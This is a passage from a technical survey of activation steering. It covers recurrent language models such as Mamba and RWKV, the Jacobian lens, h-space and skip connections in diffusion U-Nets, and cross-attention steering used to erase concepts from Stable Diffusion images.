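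State vectors also changed behaviour in both Mamba and RWKV. Combining them with residual-stream vectors usually changed behaviour slightly more than using one kind alone, but by less than the sum of their separate effects. For survival instinct in Mamba, adding the state vector slightly reduced the response. Paulo and colleagues suggest that steering the residual stream already alters the state. The update equation supports this, because the edited activation enters the state through Bₜxₜ at every later layer. They had expected the compressed state to make recurrent models easier to steer than transformers, but the measurements did not show this.

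A few sample stories show the effect of steering RWKV through its state. Paulo and colleagues built a state vector from a pair of instructions and added it only once, at the last token before the model's reply to a request for a story about dogs. A vector for French minus English produced a story in French. One for hate minus love produced a story about sullen dogs with scorched fur. With a vector for text messages minus novels, at strength 2, the whole story was "U ok?".

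A single edit thus shaped an entire reply, although the samples don't show how often this works. They also don't show that the edit itself stayed in the state throughout the reply, because once the model has written a few words of French, those words alone make more French likely.

### A direction for every word

A mean-difference vector needs examples. The Jacobian lens derives directions from the network's own derivatives and labels each with a word. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it for Anthropic's Claude models. It starts from a simple question: if one nudges the activation at layer ℓ slightly, how does the final activation change, at this token and at later ones? The Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives, gives the answer for one prompt. Averaging over token positions and 1,000 prompts gives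 one matrix per layer:

J(ℓ) = mean of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over prompts and all t′ ≥ t

The network scores a word w by comparing the final activation with a fixed vector u(w), after a normalisation step that can be ignored here. The direction for w at layer ℓ is therefore

v(w) = J(ℓ)ᵀ u(w)

Suppose activations have two coordinates, J has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and u(w) = (1, 0). Then v(w) = (1, 2). Raising the second coordinate by 0.1 changes the final activation by (0.2, 0.1), which raises the word's score by 0.2, as v(w) predicts. The averaging is meant to separate a general readiness to output the word from the concept's role in a particular prompt.

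Researchers can use the directions to read an activation, by listing the words that score highest for it, and to steer the model, by adding αv(w). Each direction belongs to the activation space of the network it came from, so only the word labels carry over directly to another model. The basic method covers only words that form a single token.

In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) extended the lens to recurrent states by taking the derivative with respect to s instead of h. They applied it to three generations of Mamba, with 1.5 to 2.8 billion parameters, and to Nemotron-3.5, a 30-billion-parameter hybrid from NVIDIA that combines Mamba-2 layers with attention. They used Pythia as the transformer control.

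### What the state reveals

Wang and Reid first used the lens to read the model without steering it. One prompt asks what lies north of the US state that contains the Space Needle. The text never mentions Seattle, but in Mamba-2 both lenses recover the name at the end of "Needle". At layer 28, the state lens then ranks Seattle first until the prompt ends. In the residual stream, Seattle drops out of the top 100 words at every layer over the words "its northern border" and returns to first place only at the last token. The pattern is reversed for a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald. May appears in the residual stream near the end but never enters the state's top 100. Mamba-2 answered both questions correctly.

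On average, reading the memory state works better than reading the residual stream. Wang and Reid tested both on six groups of tasks with known but unstated concepts, using a score from 0 to 1 that rises as the lens places the right concept nearer the top. On Mamba-2, the state lens scored higher in all six groups, with 0.80 against 0.46 for arithmetic and 0.71 against 0.30 for correcting typing errors. Combining the two readings scored higher than either alone in five groups. In the other Mamba models, the state lens scored higher than the residual stream lens in four or five groups.

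The state also keeps more of what came earlier. Wang and Reid had the models read lists of 80 words and counted how many of the words read so far appeared in the lens's top five at any layer. Near the end of the list, the state lens recovered 7.5 words in Mamba-1, 6.7 in Mamba-2, 5.9 in Mamba-3 and 3.1 in Nemotron, compared with 2.1 from Pythia's residual stream. These counts measure what the lens can recover, which may be much less than the models remember.

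A network does not necessarily use every concept that can be read from its state. When Wang and Reid removed up to ten of the strongest lens directions from Mamba-2's state at each position, all 37 answers that had been correct stayed correct. The network may have relied on the residual stream, on weaker directions, or on an encoding that a list of directions does not capture, such as the non-linear encodings found in some small recurrent networks.

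### Making the model name a different concept

In the simplest steering test, Wang and Reid asked the models to name a member of a category, such as a country. If the unedited answer was Canada, they might try to change it to Brazil. They applied the edit at every prompt token in roughly the middle half of the layers. An edit succeeded if it moved the new word from a starting rank below ten into the five most probable next tokens.

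The original method from Gurnee and colleagues exchanges the activation's coordinates along the two words' directions. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it brought the new word into the top five in 88% of trials. In the Mamba models it did far worse, and the geometry suggests why. Let a be the direction for the old word and b the direction for the new one, both of length 1. Exchanging coordinates raises the new word only if the activation currently scores higher along a than along b. Wang and Reid's alternative, sign-guarded steering, always pushes from a towards b:

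x′ = x + |x · a| (b − a)

If a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and the activation is x = (−2, 1), an exchange gives (1, −2), which lowers the new word's coordinate from 1 to −2. The guarded edit gives (−4, 3), which raises that coordinate to 3. The guarded edit is in effect activation addition along b − a, with a strength that depends on the input.

| Model | Exchange, both places | Guarded, both places | Guarded, residual stream only | Guarded, state only |
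|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 19% | 96% | 93% | 65% |
| Mamba-2 | 34% | 99% | 87% | 77% |
| Mamba-3 | 28% | 93% | 98% | 91% |
| Nemotron | 21% | 100% | 97% | 79% |

Editing both the residual stream and the memory state in Mamba-2 raised the number of successes from 114 to 333 of 335 trials. Editing the state alone was enough in most trials, although it was less effective than editing the residual stream in every model. Random directions of the same size rarely worked. When applied to the state, they never succeeded in Mamba-1 or Mamba-2 and succeeded in at most 17 of 621 trials in Nemotron.

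The comparison between the two methods is less controlled because Wang and Reid did not match the sizes of the edits. Guarded edits always push the same way, so they can accumulate over layers and tokens, while exchanges may partly cancel. In a further test on Mamba-2's state, limiting each guarded edit to a small fixed size cut successes from 258 to 49 of 335. The new word still moved up the ranking in 332 trials, and random directions still gave no successes. The guarded direction is therefore right, but much of the reported improvement may come from larger edits.

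In one test, steering clearly worked better in the state than in the residual stream. Wang and Reid inserted a word's direction while the model read a question about whether it detected an injected thought. They supplied the reply up to the point where the model had to name the word. With the direction in the state, Nemotron named the right word in 93 of 99 trials and Mamba-3 in 49 of 101. With it in the residual stream, the counts were 0 and 6. Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 almost never succeeded either way, so a recurrent state does not guarantee the ability. The injections were also very large, at eight times the average size of the activations.

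### Reasoning with the new concept

Steering a model to name Newton is easier than steering it to use Newton in answering a question. The harder test requires two steps, such as identifying Einstein from a description and then giving his first name. If an edit replaces Einstein with Newton, the model should answer "Isaac". All three Mamba models and Nemotron, steered in both the residual stream and the memory state with guarded edits, answered "Newton" instead.

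| Model | Correct before editing | Residual stream only | State only | Both places | Both places: names the new concept instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 20 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 55 |
| Mamba-2 | 25 | 12 | 2 | 6 | 37 |
| Mamba-3 | 27 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 74 |
| Nemotron | 49 | 16 | 5 | 1 | 73 |

All counts are out of 90, and the three middle columns show how many times the model gave the requested answer after a guarded edit. The models answered many of the original questions wrongly, so even a perfect edit would be unlikely to reach 90. Mamba-3's 16 successes from editing the state alone seem respectable given that it answered only 27 questions correctly before the edit. In one of the 16 cases, the unedited model already gave the requested answer.

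Steering the residual stream and the memory state together can work worse than steering only one of them, even though reading from both works better. The clearest case is Mamba-3, where the state edit alone succeeded in 16 cases and all 16 failed when the residual-stream edit was added. In 11 of them, the model named the new concept instead of answering the question. For example, when an elephant was replaced with a snake in a question about the animal's nose, the state edit produced the requested answer, "tongue", but the combined edit produced "snake". In Nemotron, adding the state edit to the residual-stream edit reduced the successes from 16 to 1.

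Part of the explanation may be that the lens defines each word's direction as the one that most raises that word's score. Pushing hard along that direction makes the model say the word, which counts as success in the naming test but failure in the reasoning test. Wang and Reid list several possible causes, including competition between possible outputs, conflict with the prompt, damage to the relation being asked about, and the accumulating size of the edit, but their saved outputs aren't enough to distinguish these.

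The results also depend on the edit used. An older version without the guard, x′ = x + (x · a)(b − a), was much worse at naming in Mamba-2 but better at reasoning in several models. On reasoning, it produced 31 of 90 requested answers when applied to Nemotron's residual stream, and 14 in Mamba-3 when applied to both the residual stream and the memory state. Choosing an edit by its naming results alone would have led to the wrong method for the reasoning tasks.

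The gap between naming and reasoning also appears in transformers. In Pythia, guarded edits put the new word in the top five in 298 of 399 naming trials but produced only 2 of 90 requested answers, even though the model named the new concept in 72 of those 90 cases. In an earlier study by Wang and Reid, a larger transformer, Qwen3.6-27B, gave 47 of 90 requested answers with the unguarded edit. The models differ in size and training as well as architecture, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of recurrence. The better place to edit for reasoning also varied within the Mamba family, from the residual stream in Mamba-2 to the state in Mamba-3.

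### Multiplying activations instead of adding a vector

Steering can also aim to improve a model's general performance. Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, looked for a layer where Mamba seemed to force too much information through too few channels. In the 130-million-parameter version, they chose layer 20 of 24. They multiplied 435 of the 768 components of that layer's activations (which they call subspaces) by 5 and another 155 by 2, and left the rest unchanged. The method uses no concept vector. Multiplying a component with value z by 5 adds 4z, so the size and sign of the edit depend entirely on the input.

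The averages in the paper's text are hard to reconcile. They include a mean improvement of 23.32% over six benchmarks for Mamba, but also a "biggest" improvement of 17.5%. The tables are a better guide and show modest gains on three collections of long-context tests.

| Model | RULER, before and after | Long Range Arena, before and after | LongBench v2, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba 130M | 72.6 → 78.3 | 52.0 → 60.9 | 83.8 → 87.3 |
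| Mamba 1.4B | 84.2 → 86.2 | 56.1 → 63.6 | 82.6 → 85.9 |
| Mamba 2.8B | 85.1 → 86.8 | 65.6 → 67.5 | 84.4 → 87.1 |

The gains on the first two collections are smaller in larger models. The contexts were short for tests of this kind, at 1,000, 100 and 256 tokens. On LongBench v2, all three models had 100% accuracy before steering, and most of the rise in the average came from a measure of confidence.

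In one table, the steered 130-million-parameter model scores 72.5% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, the same as the unsteered baseline. Steering random components of the same layer lowered the score to 67.0%, and steering neighbouring layers lowered it to between 59% and 69%. The selection procedure therefore avoided lowering the score on this test but did not improve it. On the text that Sunku Mohan and colleagues used for tuning, steering with a multiplier of 5 raised next-token accuracy from 47.0% to 48.5%, and a multiplier of 20 lowered it to 41.6%.

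Their explanation is that amplification relieves a bottleneck. But in a separate experiment, removing layer 20's activations raised accuracy from 63.5% to 77.0%, and setting the selected components to zero raised it to 78.0%. If deleting these activations helps more than amplifying them, the benefit may come from disrupting something harmful in that layer, and the gains from amplification are weak evidence that the components carry useful information that steering can strengthen.

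## The U-Net bottleneck and the skip connections around it

The U-Nets in diffusion image generators carry information along two routes, one through the bottleneck (h-space) and one around it through the skip connections. Adding a vector in h-space can make a face smile or look older, but it has less effect on what the decoder receives through the skip connections. Mamba also has two routes, so an edit to its memory state can leave unedited information in the residual stream.

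In *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2023) found steering directions in h-space independently of the work on language models. They started from generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator that turns a list of numbers into a picture in a single pass. Shifting those numbers in a suitable direction could already add a smile. The nearest equivalent in a diffusion model is the noise that generation starts from, but editing it directly tends to distort the image or change the wrong thing.

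### Shifting only half of the denoising step

Let xₜ be the noisy image at timestep t, ε the network's estimate of the noise in it, and aₜ a number that rises towards 1 as the image becomes cleaner. Timesteps count down. In the deterministic version of the sampling procedure, the next image is

xₜ₋₁ = √aₜ₋₁ · P + D

P = (xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · ε) / √aₜ

D = √(1 − aₜ₋₁) · ε

P is the network's current prediction of the clean image. D points back towards the noisy image and adds back slightly less noise than P leaves out.

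Suppose an edit changes ε by δ at a step where aₜ is 0.495 and aₜ₋₁ is 0.5. The first term of xₜ₋₁ changes by −0.714δ and the second by +0.707δ, so the next image changes by only −0.007δ. Kwon and colleagues prove that the two changes nearly cancel whenever the step is small. Their remedy is the asymmetric reverse process. At each step they run the network twice, once with a shift Δh added at the bottleneck and once without it, and use the edited estimate only in P:

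xₜ₋₁ = √aₜ₋₁ · P(with Δh) + D(without Δh)

In the example, the full −0.714δ then reaches the next image, about a hundred times as much as before.

A shift applied to both terms can still steer the image despite the near-cancellation. In an ordinary step, the same factor of −0.007 multiplies ε, and over hundreds of steps these small contributions turn noise into a picture. A shift that points the same way at every step should add up too. Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, put the shift into both terms and obtained very similar edits after adjusting its strength. Shifting both terms also takes one pass through the network per step instead of two. The asymmetric process is therefore better understood as a way to strengthen steering than as a requirement for it.

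### Four claims about h-space

Kwon and colleagues trained their shifts instead of computing them as differences of means. The training uses CLIP, a pair of networks that place images and captions in a common space. It adjusts Δh until the change in the image, measured in that space, points in the same direction as the change from "face" to "smiling face", with a penalty for altering the predicted image too much. In most experiments, a small network produces Δh from the current bottleneck activation and the timestep, so the edit can differ between images.

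They claim four properties for h-space. The first is homogeneity, meaning the same shift has the same effect on different images. A shift optimised to make one person smile also made others smile, whereas a shift to ε optimised in the same way distorted the other faces. Averaging the shifts for 20 images gave almost the same results as computing a separate shift for each. The average is a fixed vector, which makes it relevant to the comparison with language models.

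The second property is linearity. Scaling a shift changed the attribute gradually, and adding the shifts for two or three attributes changed all of them. Negative strengths also worked, although training had used only positive ones, but the cheese vector in the maze agent worked with only one sign.

To test robustness, the third property, they added random vectors of the same length as the smile shift. In h-space the images changed only slightly and stayed realistic, while in ε they were severely distorted. The h-space result also serves as a random control, because it shows that a shift of this size does not produce a smile in just any direction.

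The last claim is that the shift is consistent across timesteps. Averaging it over timesteps as well as images still gave similar edits, with occasional slight differences in hair, although the best direction gradually changes as the noise level falls.

The evidence for all four properties is mostly example images. The paper's main numerical comparison is with DiffusionCLIP, a method that retrains the whole generator for each edit. Eighty participants preferred the h-space edits overall in 94.9% of comparisons for ordinary changes to faces, 63.1% for changes outside the training data, such as turning a person into a Pixar character, and 76.8% for churches. These preferences show that the edits look good, but not that one vector works for every image. DiffusionCLIP preserved the layout of faces slightly better.

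Homogeneity has limits even in the researchers' own experiments. In a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of varied photographs, a single orange, a pile of oranges and a sliced orange had different bottleneck representations, so the researchers had to gather similar images before they could find a direction.

### Directions from labels, variation and gradients

Haas and colleagues made the method more like the one used in language models. They subtracted the bottleneck activations for an unsmiling person from those for a smiling person. Adding a fifth of the difference while generating a third person made that person smile. They also computed mean-difference vectors for 40 attributes, using the generated faces that a classifier scored highest and lowest on each. The smile direction stabilized after a few labelled examples when computed from bottleneck activations, but needed more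 than 200 when computed from the starting noise.

These vectors have side effects. The researchers steered faces along five directions and used CLIP to measure the change in each attribute, averaging over ten sets of 100 faces. They then removed from each direction v₁ the part that overlapped with another direction v₂:

v = v₁ − (v₁ · v₂ / ‖v₂‖²) v₂

With several unwanted attributes, the method removes the overlap with all of them together.

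| Direction | Effect on its own attribute | Largest side effect | Own attribute after removal | Largest side effect after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.26 | 0.31 (gender) | 0.24 | 0.20 (glasses) |
| Glasses | 0.32 | 0.68 (age) | 0.38 | 0.36 (hat) |
| Age | 0.74 | 0.66 (gender) | 0.59 | 0.38 (glasses) |
| Gender | 0.66 | 0.58 (age) | 0.39 | 0.20 (smile) |
| Hat | 0.41 | 0.66 (gender) | 0.44 | 0.13 (smile) |

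Before the removal, three of the five directions changed some other attribute more than their own. Afterwards none did, but the glasses direction's effect on hats rose from 0.14 to 0.36. Making two vectors perpendicular does not guarantee that their effects are separate, which agrees with the finding in language models that similarity between vectors poorly predicts side effects.

Haas and colleagues also found directions without labels by applying principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, to the bottleneck at each timestep. On faces, the leading components corresponded to pose, gender, age and smiling. Random directions of equal length changed the image little at low strength and ruined it at high strength. A second method uses the derivative of ε with respect to h for a single image to pick the directions that change ε most. These directions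 produced more local edits, such as closing the eyes or raising the eyebrows, and had similar effects on other faces.

The directions from both methods were harder to interpret on models trained on churches and bedrooms. One likely reason is that the face photographs are aligned. They are cropped so that eyes and mouths fall in roughly the same place, so an activation pattern tied to a grid position means the same thing in every picture. The maze agent's top-right vector transferred between mazes for a similar reason.

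Unlabelled methods also need a way to keep the images realistic. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a set of directions so that a second network could identify which one had produced a given change. When they used only a penalty on pixel changes, the directions learned from handwritten digits turned every digit into a fixed, meaningless pattern. They had to add a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish edited images from unedited ones, and train the directions to fool it. Others have obtained directions by training sparse autoencoders on h-space.

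### Why the bottleneck does not determine the image

In the face model that Haas and colleagues used, the bottleneck activation has 512 channels on an 8 × 8 grid, or 32,768 numbers, compared with 196,608 in the image. A point in h-space consists of one such activation per timestep, and a steering direction has the same shape.

Even the full stack doesn't fix the picture, because the decoder has other inputs. With g for the skip features, each noise estimate is

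ε = decoder(h, g)

Adding Δh changes the bottleneck activations but not the skip connections. Swapping the whole stack of bottleneck activations between two generated faces, while keeping the starting noise unchanged, exchanged features such as gender but not the backgrounds.

An edit at one timestep slightly alters the next noisy image, and the encoder then computes both h and g from that altered image. A bottleneck edit can therefore change the skip features, but only indirectly and over several steps. This is plausibly one reason Kwon and colleagues got too little change when they edited for too few timesteps.

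They also tried editing the other layers of the U-Net. Edits to the six earliest layers had almost no visible effect, edits to the two layers next to the bottleneck worked but were hard to tune, and edits to later layers produced severe artefacts. They had favoured the bottleneck partly because no skip connection feeds into it.

### What passes through the skips in face models

*Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models*, by Jeong, Kwon and Uh (2023), tests more closely what the bottleneck and the skip connections each carry. The researchers converted two photographs back into starting noise, then regenerated the first while replacing its bottleneck activations with those of the second. The resulting image showed the person from the second photograph with the colours and background of the first, but it was badly distorted.

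They traced the distortion to a mismatch between the bottleneck activation and the skip features. The lengths of the two had a correlation of roughly 0.3 or more when both came from the same image. The correlation was about zero when they came from different images, a combination the decoder was never trained on.

Their first remedy was to rescale the second activation to the length of the first, then rotate the first activation partway towards it. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when a set of generated images more closely resembles real ones. The distance was 49.9 when they added the two activations, 36.9 when they took a weighted average and 32.1 when they used the rotation. Steering vectors usually make smaller changes than these swaps, but a strong one can also change the length of h while leaving the skip features unchanged.

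The second remedy changes the noisy image, xₜ. The researchers look for a nearby xₜ that would lead the unedited network to predict roughly the same clean image as the injection produced. The encoder then computes both the bottleneck and the skips from this new input, so they are consistent again.

Fifty people judged which photograph had supplied each attribute of the mixed faces. They chose the photograph that supplied the bottleneck activations in 94% of cases for glasses, 75% for the jaw line, 72% for the nose and 63% for the expression, but in only 9% for make-up, 6% for skin colour and 4% for hair colour. The method's second remedy deliberately restores some of the original image, including make-up and hair colour, so these figures probably exaggerate the difference between the two groups of attributes. Swaps made without that remedy still show a difference in the same direction.

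On this evidence, the skip connections weaken bottleneck edits to colour and background but leave edits to shape and expression largely intact. This also explains why steering a face towards a smile can leave the hair and background unchanged. Kwon and colleagues report, as a limitation, that their edits seldom changed a picture's overall style or the objects around its main subject.

### A different division in Stable Diffusion

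These models generate faces, dogs or buildings without a text prompt. Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of text-to-image generators, runs its U-Net on a compressed version of the image and feeds the prompt into many layers through attention. In *Training-Free Style and Content Transfer by Leveraging U-Net Skip Connections*, Schaerf, Alfarano and colleagues (2025) swapped parts of the U-Net's activations between two images in Stable Diffusion 2 and found that swapping h-space had an almost imperceptible effect.

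Swapping skip features had a large effect only at some depths. Swapping the three skips nearest the bottleneck changed little. In the next group, two skips together carried most of the spatial structure. When the researchers moved that group from a picture of an elephant on the savannah into one of a zebra, the result had the elephant's outline and the savannah's layout, but the zebra picture's stripes and colours. Swapping skips further out produced random distortions or something like a blend of two photographs.

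In the face models, the skips seem to carry colour and background, while the bottleneck carries much of the shape. In Stable Diffusion 2, these particular skips carry shape and layout, and the main route through the decoder carries colour and texture. An edit that leaves the skips unchanged can therefore miss different attributes in different models. The prompt may explain part of this difference. During a swap, the decoder still receives the second image's prompt through attention, so it can rebuild much of what the swapped bottleneck would have changed.

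Skip features can also be the place to steer. Schaerf and colleagues control the strength of a swap with

g′ = g(B) + γ (g(A) − g(B))

This is activation addition, where the vector is the difference between two images' skip features. A strength of 1 swaps the features completely, and a higher strength moves them further in the same direction.

Jeong and colleagues did get visible effects from the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion. Their injection had a similar but less clear effect in version 2, with more of the second image's meaning coming through. The result depended on how they handled classifier-free guidance, and injecting only into the pass without the prompt worked poorly. The guidance formula may explain this. At their guidance weight of 9, a change δ in the estimate without the prompt moves the combined estimate by (1 − 9)δ = −8δ, which pushes it strongly in the wrong direction.

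In *SCALEX*, Zeng, Chen and Wong (2025) took h-space vectors directly from prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Activations recorded during ordinary generation were noisy and depended heavily on the timestep, so the researchers used a version of the model adapted to predict the finished image in one step. They averaged the vectors for a concept, such as curly hair, and adding this average during generation gave new images that attribute.

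Adding a vector can work where swapping in values from another image has almost no effect, because experimenters can make the added vector as strong as they like. But all three results rest largely on chosen examples and use different model versions, so it is unclear how much control the bottleneck gives in text-to-image models. The attention layers are the main alternative place to intervene.

### Weakening the bypass during training

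Training a network with weaker skips might keep information from bypassing the bottleneck. Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning*, trained diffusion autoencoders this way. In these models, one network compresses an image into a short code, and a diffusion U-Net uses the code to rebuild the image from noise. The method changes training rather than steering activations, but it is relevant here because the researchers measured both what the skips contribute and how well the code separates properties such as an object's shape and the colour of the floor.

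Setting all skip features to zero raised the reconstruction error from 0.0020 to 0.1573 on a dataset of simple coloured shapes. One of three separation scores improved, from 0.399 to 0.439, and the other two fell slightly. Forcing information through the bottleneck therefore lost detail without reliably making the code better organised.

The researchers instead gate the skip connections. They multiply the skip features by learned factors that start near zero, and add the result to the decoder's features rather than supplying it as a separate input. Early in training, the decoder must therefore rely on the main route and the code, but the bypass can open later. Together with a changed code network and training schedule, the gated U-Net reduced the reconstruction error to about 0.0005. The full method's average separation score was 0.757, compared with 0.656 for the original system, but changing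 only the weighting of the training loss in the original system gave 0.767. The full method's clearer advantage was that its results varied about half as much between training runs. The researchers did not test whether gated skips make a trained generator easier to steer.

### Residual streams and diffusion transformers

A residual connection in a transformer is also a kind of skip connection, but it has the opposite effect on steering because it preserves the edit by carrying the added vector past every later layer. If the experimenter adds the vector at every token position, all information from the input must pass through an edited activation to reach the output.

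Information can partly bypass an edit that does not cover the whole residual stream at every token. If an experimenter adds the vector at only one token, later tokens can still attend to unedited ones. If the experimenter edits the output of a single attention layer before the network adds it to the stream, the stream still carries earlier information past the edit. Mamba-2's residual stream may likewise have compensated for the loss of the concept directions that Wang and Reid removed from its memory state. In each case, the experimenter can block the bypass by editing more places. The same is true of a U-Net in principle, but its skip connections carry features at several resolutions, and a vector from the bottleneck does not fit any of them.

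The standard diffusion transformer has neither the U-Net's bottleneck nor the skip connections around it. Every block takes in and outputs the same number of image patches, each represented by a vector of the same length. No layer has to summarise the whole image on a small grid, so there is no obvious counterpart to h-space. Some versions add skip connections from early blocks to late ones, but these don't create a bottleneck. Experimenters therefore have to search for a good block to steer, as they do in a language model.

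## Attention layers of text-to-image U-Nets and the denoising timesteps

The U-Net in a text-to-image model has attention layers at many depths, so experimenters aren't limited to steering it at the bottleneck. But generation often takes 30 or 50 timesteps, and a steering vector that works at one timestep may not work at another.

Both kinds of attention layer in these networks compute an output for each image patch k as a weighted sum

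output(k) = Σ wₖⱼ uⱼ

where the weights wₖⱼ depend on how well patch k matches item j. In cross-attention, the vectors uⱼ come from the tokens of the prompt, and the text enters the picture only through these layers. In self-attention, they come from the patches of the image itself, so one part of the picture can influence another. The network adds each output to the patch's running sum.

### Vectors from paired prompts

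In *CASteer*, Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025) applied mean-difference steering to the cross-attention outputs of Stable Diffusion, mainly to keep unwanted content out of its images. To find a vector for the cartoon dog Snoopy, they generated images from 50 pairs of prompts such as "junco, with Snoopy" and "junco" (a small bird), using the same starting noise for both images in a pair. For each cross-attention layer and timestep, they averaged the outputs over all patches and prompts in each set, subtracted the average without Snoopy from the average with Snoopy, and scaled the result to length 1. Averaging over patches discards the layout, so the vector applies anywhere in the picture, like the Sokoban probe directions that work on any square.

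To erase Snoopy, they subtract more of s from patches that contain more of it. For a patch with cross-attention output c,

c′ = c − β (s · c) s

At β = 1, this clamps the component of c along s to zero. Gaintseva and colleagues use β = 2, which reverses the component and keeps the length of c unchanged. If s = (1, 0), the output (3, 4) becomes (−3, 4), and both have length 5. The same edit turns (−1, 2) into (1, 2), which adds the Snoopy concept to a patch that had none of it. A clipped version of the method therefore leaves a patch unchanged when s · c is negative. Clipping matters more at high strengths. In SANA, a diffusion transformer, raising β from 2 to 4 while erasing nudity increased the number of exposed body parts that a detector found from 9 to 21 without clipping, but the number stayed at 2 with clipping.

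In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the clipped method reduced the number of detected body parts from 646 to 7 on a set of test prompts, while the next-best method left 18. Image quality on ordinary captions did not decline. Erasing Snoopy lowered its CLIP score, a measure of how well the pictures match the name, from 78.5 to 48.5.

Erasing Snoopy with the steering vector also lowered the Mickey score of Mickey Mouse pictures from 74.7 to 70.4. DoCo, which retrains the model, erased Snoopy about as well and left the Mickey score at 74.4. But when Gaintseva and colleagues used each method to erase Mickey and then prompted for "a mouse from Disneyland", DoCo often failed to remove him, while steering usually succeeded. The vector seems to capture indirect references to a character in addition to the name.

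### A constant shift or a fitted map

Gaintseva and colleagues also tried plain activation addition, subtracting the same amount of s from every patch. At a strength of 1, the Snoopy score fell only from 78.5 to 76.3. At a strength of 2, it fell to 72.7, but erasing nudity at that strength raised the Fréchet inception distance on ordinary captions from about 14 to 55. A constant strength damaged the images before it removed the concept. Part of the problem may be that the researchers did not tune a separate constant for each layer and timestep, since cross-attention outputs probably differ in size between them. A constant shift did add concepts such as hats and apples in a handful of examples.

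Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, offer another alternative to the constant shift. Their method, activation transport, treats each coordinate of an activation separately. It collects the coordinate's values on prompts without a property and on prompts with it, sorts both lists, and fits a straight line from one to the other:

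T(a) = ωa + b

The experimenter then moves each value part of the way, with a strength λ between 0 and 1:

a′ = (1 − λ)a + λT(a)

Suppose a coordinate takes the values 0, 2 and 4 without the property, and 5, 6 and 7 with it. A mean-difference vector adds 4 to each value, which gives 4, 6 and 8, so two of the three fall outside the target range. The fitted line, ωx + b with ω = 0.5 and b = 5, gives 5, 6 and 7. When the two sets of values have the same spread, ω is 1 and the method reduces to adding the difference of means. Rodríguez and colleagues fit the maps one layer at a time, with the earlier maps already in place, because an edit at one layer changes what later layers receive.

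They fitted maps for six styles, such as cyberpunk and watercolour, using 2,048 captions with and without words describing the style. In a four-step version of SDXL, a larger successor to the early Stable Diffusion models, applying the maps at full strength raised the share of images that CLIP classified as being in the style from about 12% to about 95%. The images kept about 80% of their similarity to the original prompt.

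A competing method that shifts activations along a classifier's direction could also control style. It worked best at a strength of 2 on SDXL and 1 on FLUX, a diffusion transformer, whereas activation transport worked best at λ = 1 on both. The classifier-based method also tended to exaggerate the style and distort the content. It did even worse at removing objects that the prompt says should be absent. Prompts such as "a pink elephant is missing" often make these models draw the elephant.

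The main gain from the fitted map is therefore a strength setting that needs little tuning. On text, it reduced toxic output no more than a mean shift did. In one small model, the two methods cut toxicity by factors of 7.5 and 7.7. For adding concepts to text, the fitted map again worked best at about λ = 1, while the mean shift needed about 2.5. Rodríguez and colleagues used image generators with only four denoising steps, so their results are weak evidence about whether one map would suit 30 or 50 steps.

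### One vector for thirty steps

Gaintseva and colleagues computed steering vectors on SDXL-Turbo, a version of SDXL fine-tuned to produce an image in one to four steps. They ran it for a single step per prompt, which gave one vector per cross-attention layer, and applied these vectors at all 30 steps of the ordinary SDXL. Computing the vectors from 50 prompt pairs took about seven minutes.

Vectors borrowed from SDXL-Turbo worked in SDXL, lowering the Snoopy score from 74.3 to 48.7 and the number of detected body parts from 282 to 26. Erasing Van Gogh's style reduced the share of requested Van Gogh pictures that GPT-4o recognised as such from 95% to zero. This is also a transfer between two networks, but an easy one, because fine-tuning SDXL into SDXL-Turbo probably left the meaning of most coordinates intact. Vectors from Stable Diffusion 1.4 also worked in version 1.5.

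The SDXL experiment does not show how much worse the results are when all steps share one vector, because it has no comparison with vectors computed at each step. Another test, on Stable Diffusion 1.4, does show this by comparing separate vectors for all 50 steps with vectors from the first step only, using clipping in both cases. The last two columns show how much erasing Snoopy changed pictures of other subjects, measured by the Fréchet inception distance from the originals.

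| Vectors | Snoopy score | Body parts detected | Change to dogs | Change to legislators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5 | 646 | – | – |
| One per step | 48.5 | 7 | 31.8 | 37.1 |
| First step only | 50.8 | 10 | 49.8 | 52.5 |

The shared vectors erase almost as well but disturb unrelated pictures more. They probably work because the network computes the cross-attention vectors uⱼ from the prompt alone. The uⱼ are therefore the same at every timestep, and only their weights change as the picture takes shape. The difference between "junco, with Snoopy" and "junco" thus has much the same form at the first step, when the image is pure noise, as at the last.

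Without clipping, sharing also makes the edit a multiplication by a fixed matrix, I − βssᵀ. In SDXL, experimenters can multiply this matrix into the layer's weights in advance, so steering adds no time to generation.

The effect of steering also depends on which layers are steered. Steering any single cross-attention layer of SDXL had a negligible effect. Steering only the last 36 erased Van Gogh's style and altered other artists' styles less than steering all the layers did, but it lowered the score for Snoopy only to 57.2.

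### Directions at different noise levels

Cross-attention is a favourable case for steering because the prompt does not get noisier. A direction taken from the image's own activations has to keep working as the noise level changes. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (Wang, Belkin and Wang, 2026) studied such directions in a U-Net that takes no prompt and was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks.

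Linear probes were trained to predict an image's class from the activations at each noise level. With activations recorded during generation and labelled with the class of the finished picture, the probes did better than chance even at high noise. With real photographs that had noise added, they were close to chance at high noise and exceeded 80% accuracy only when there was almost no noise.

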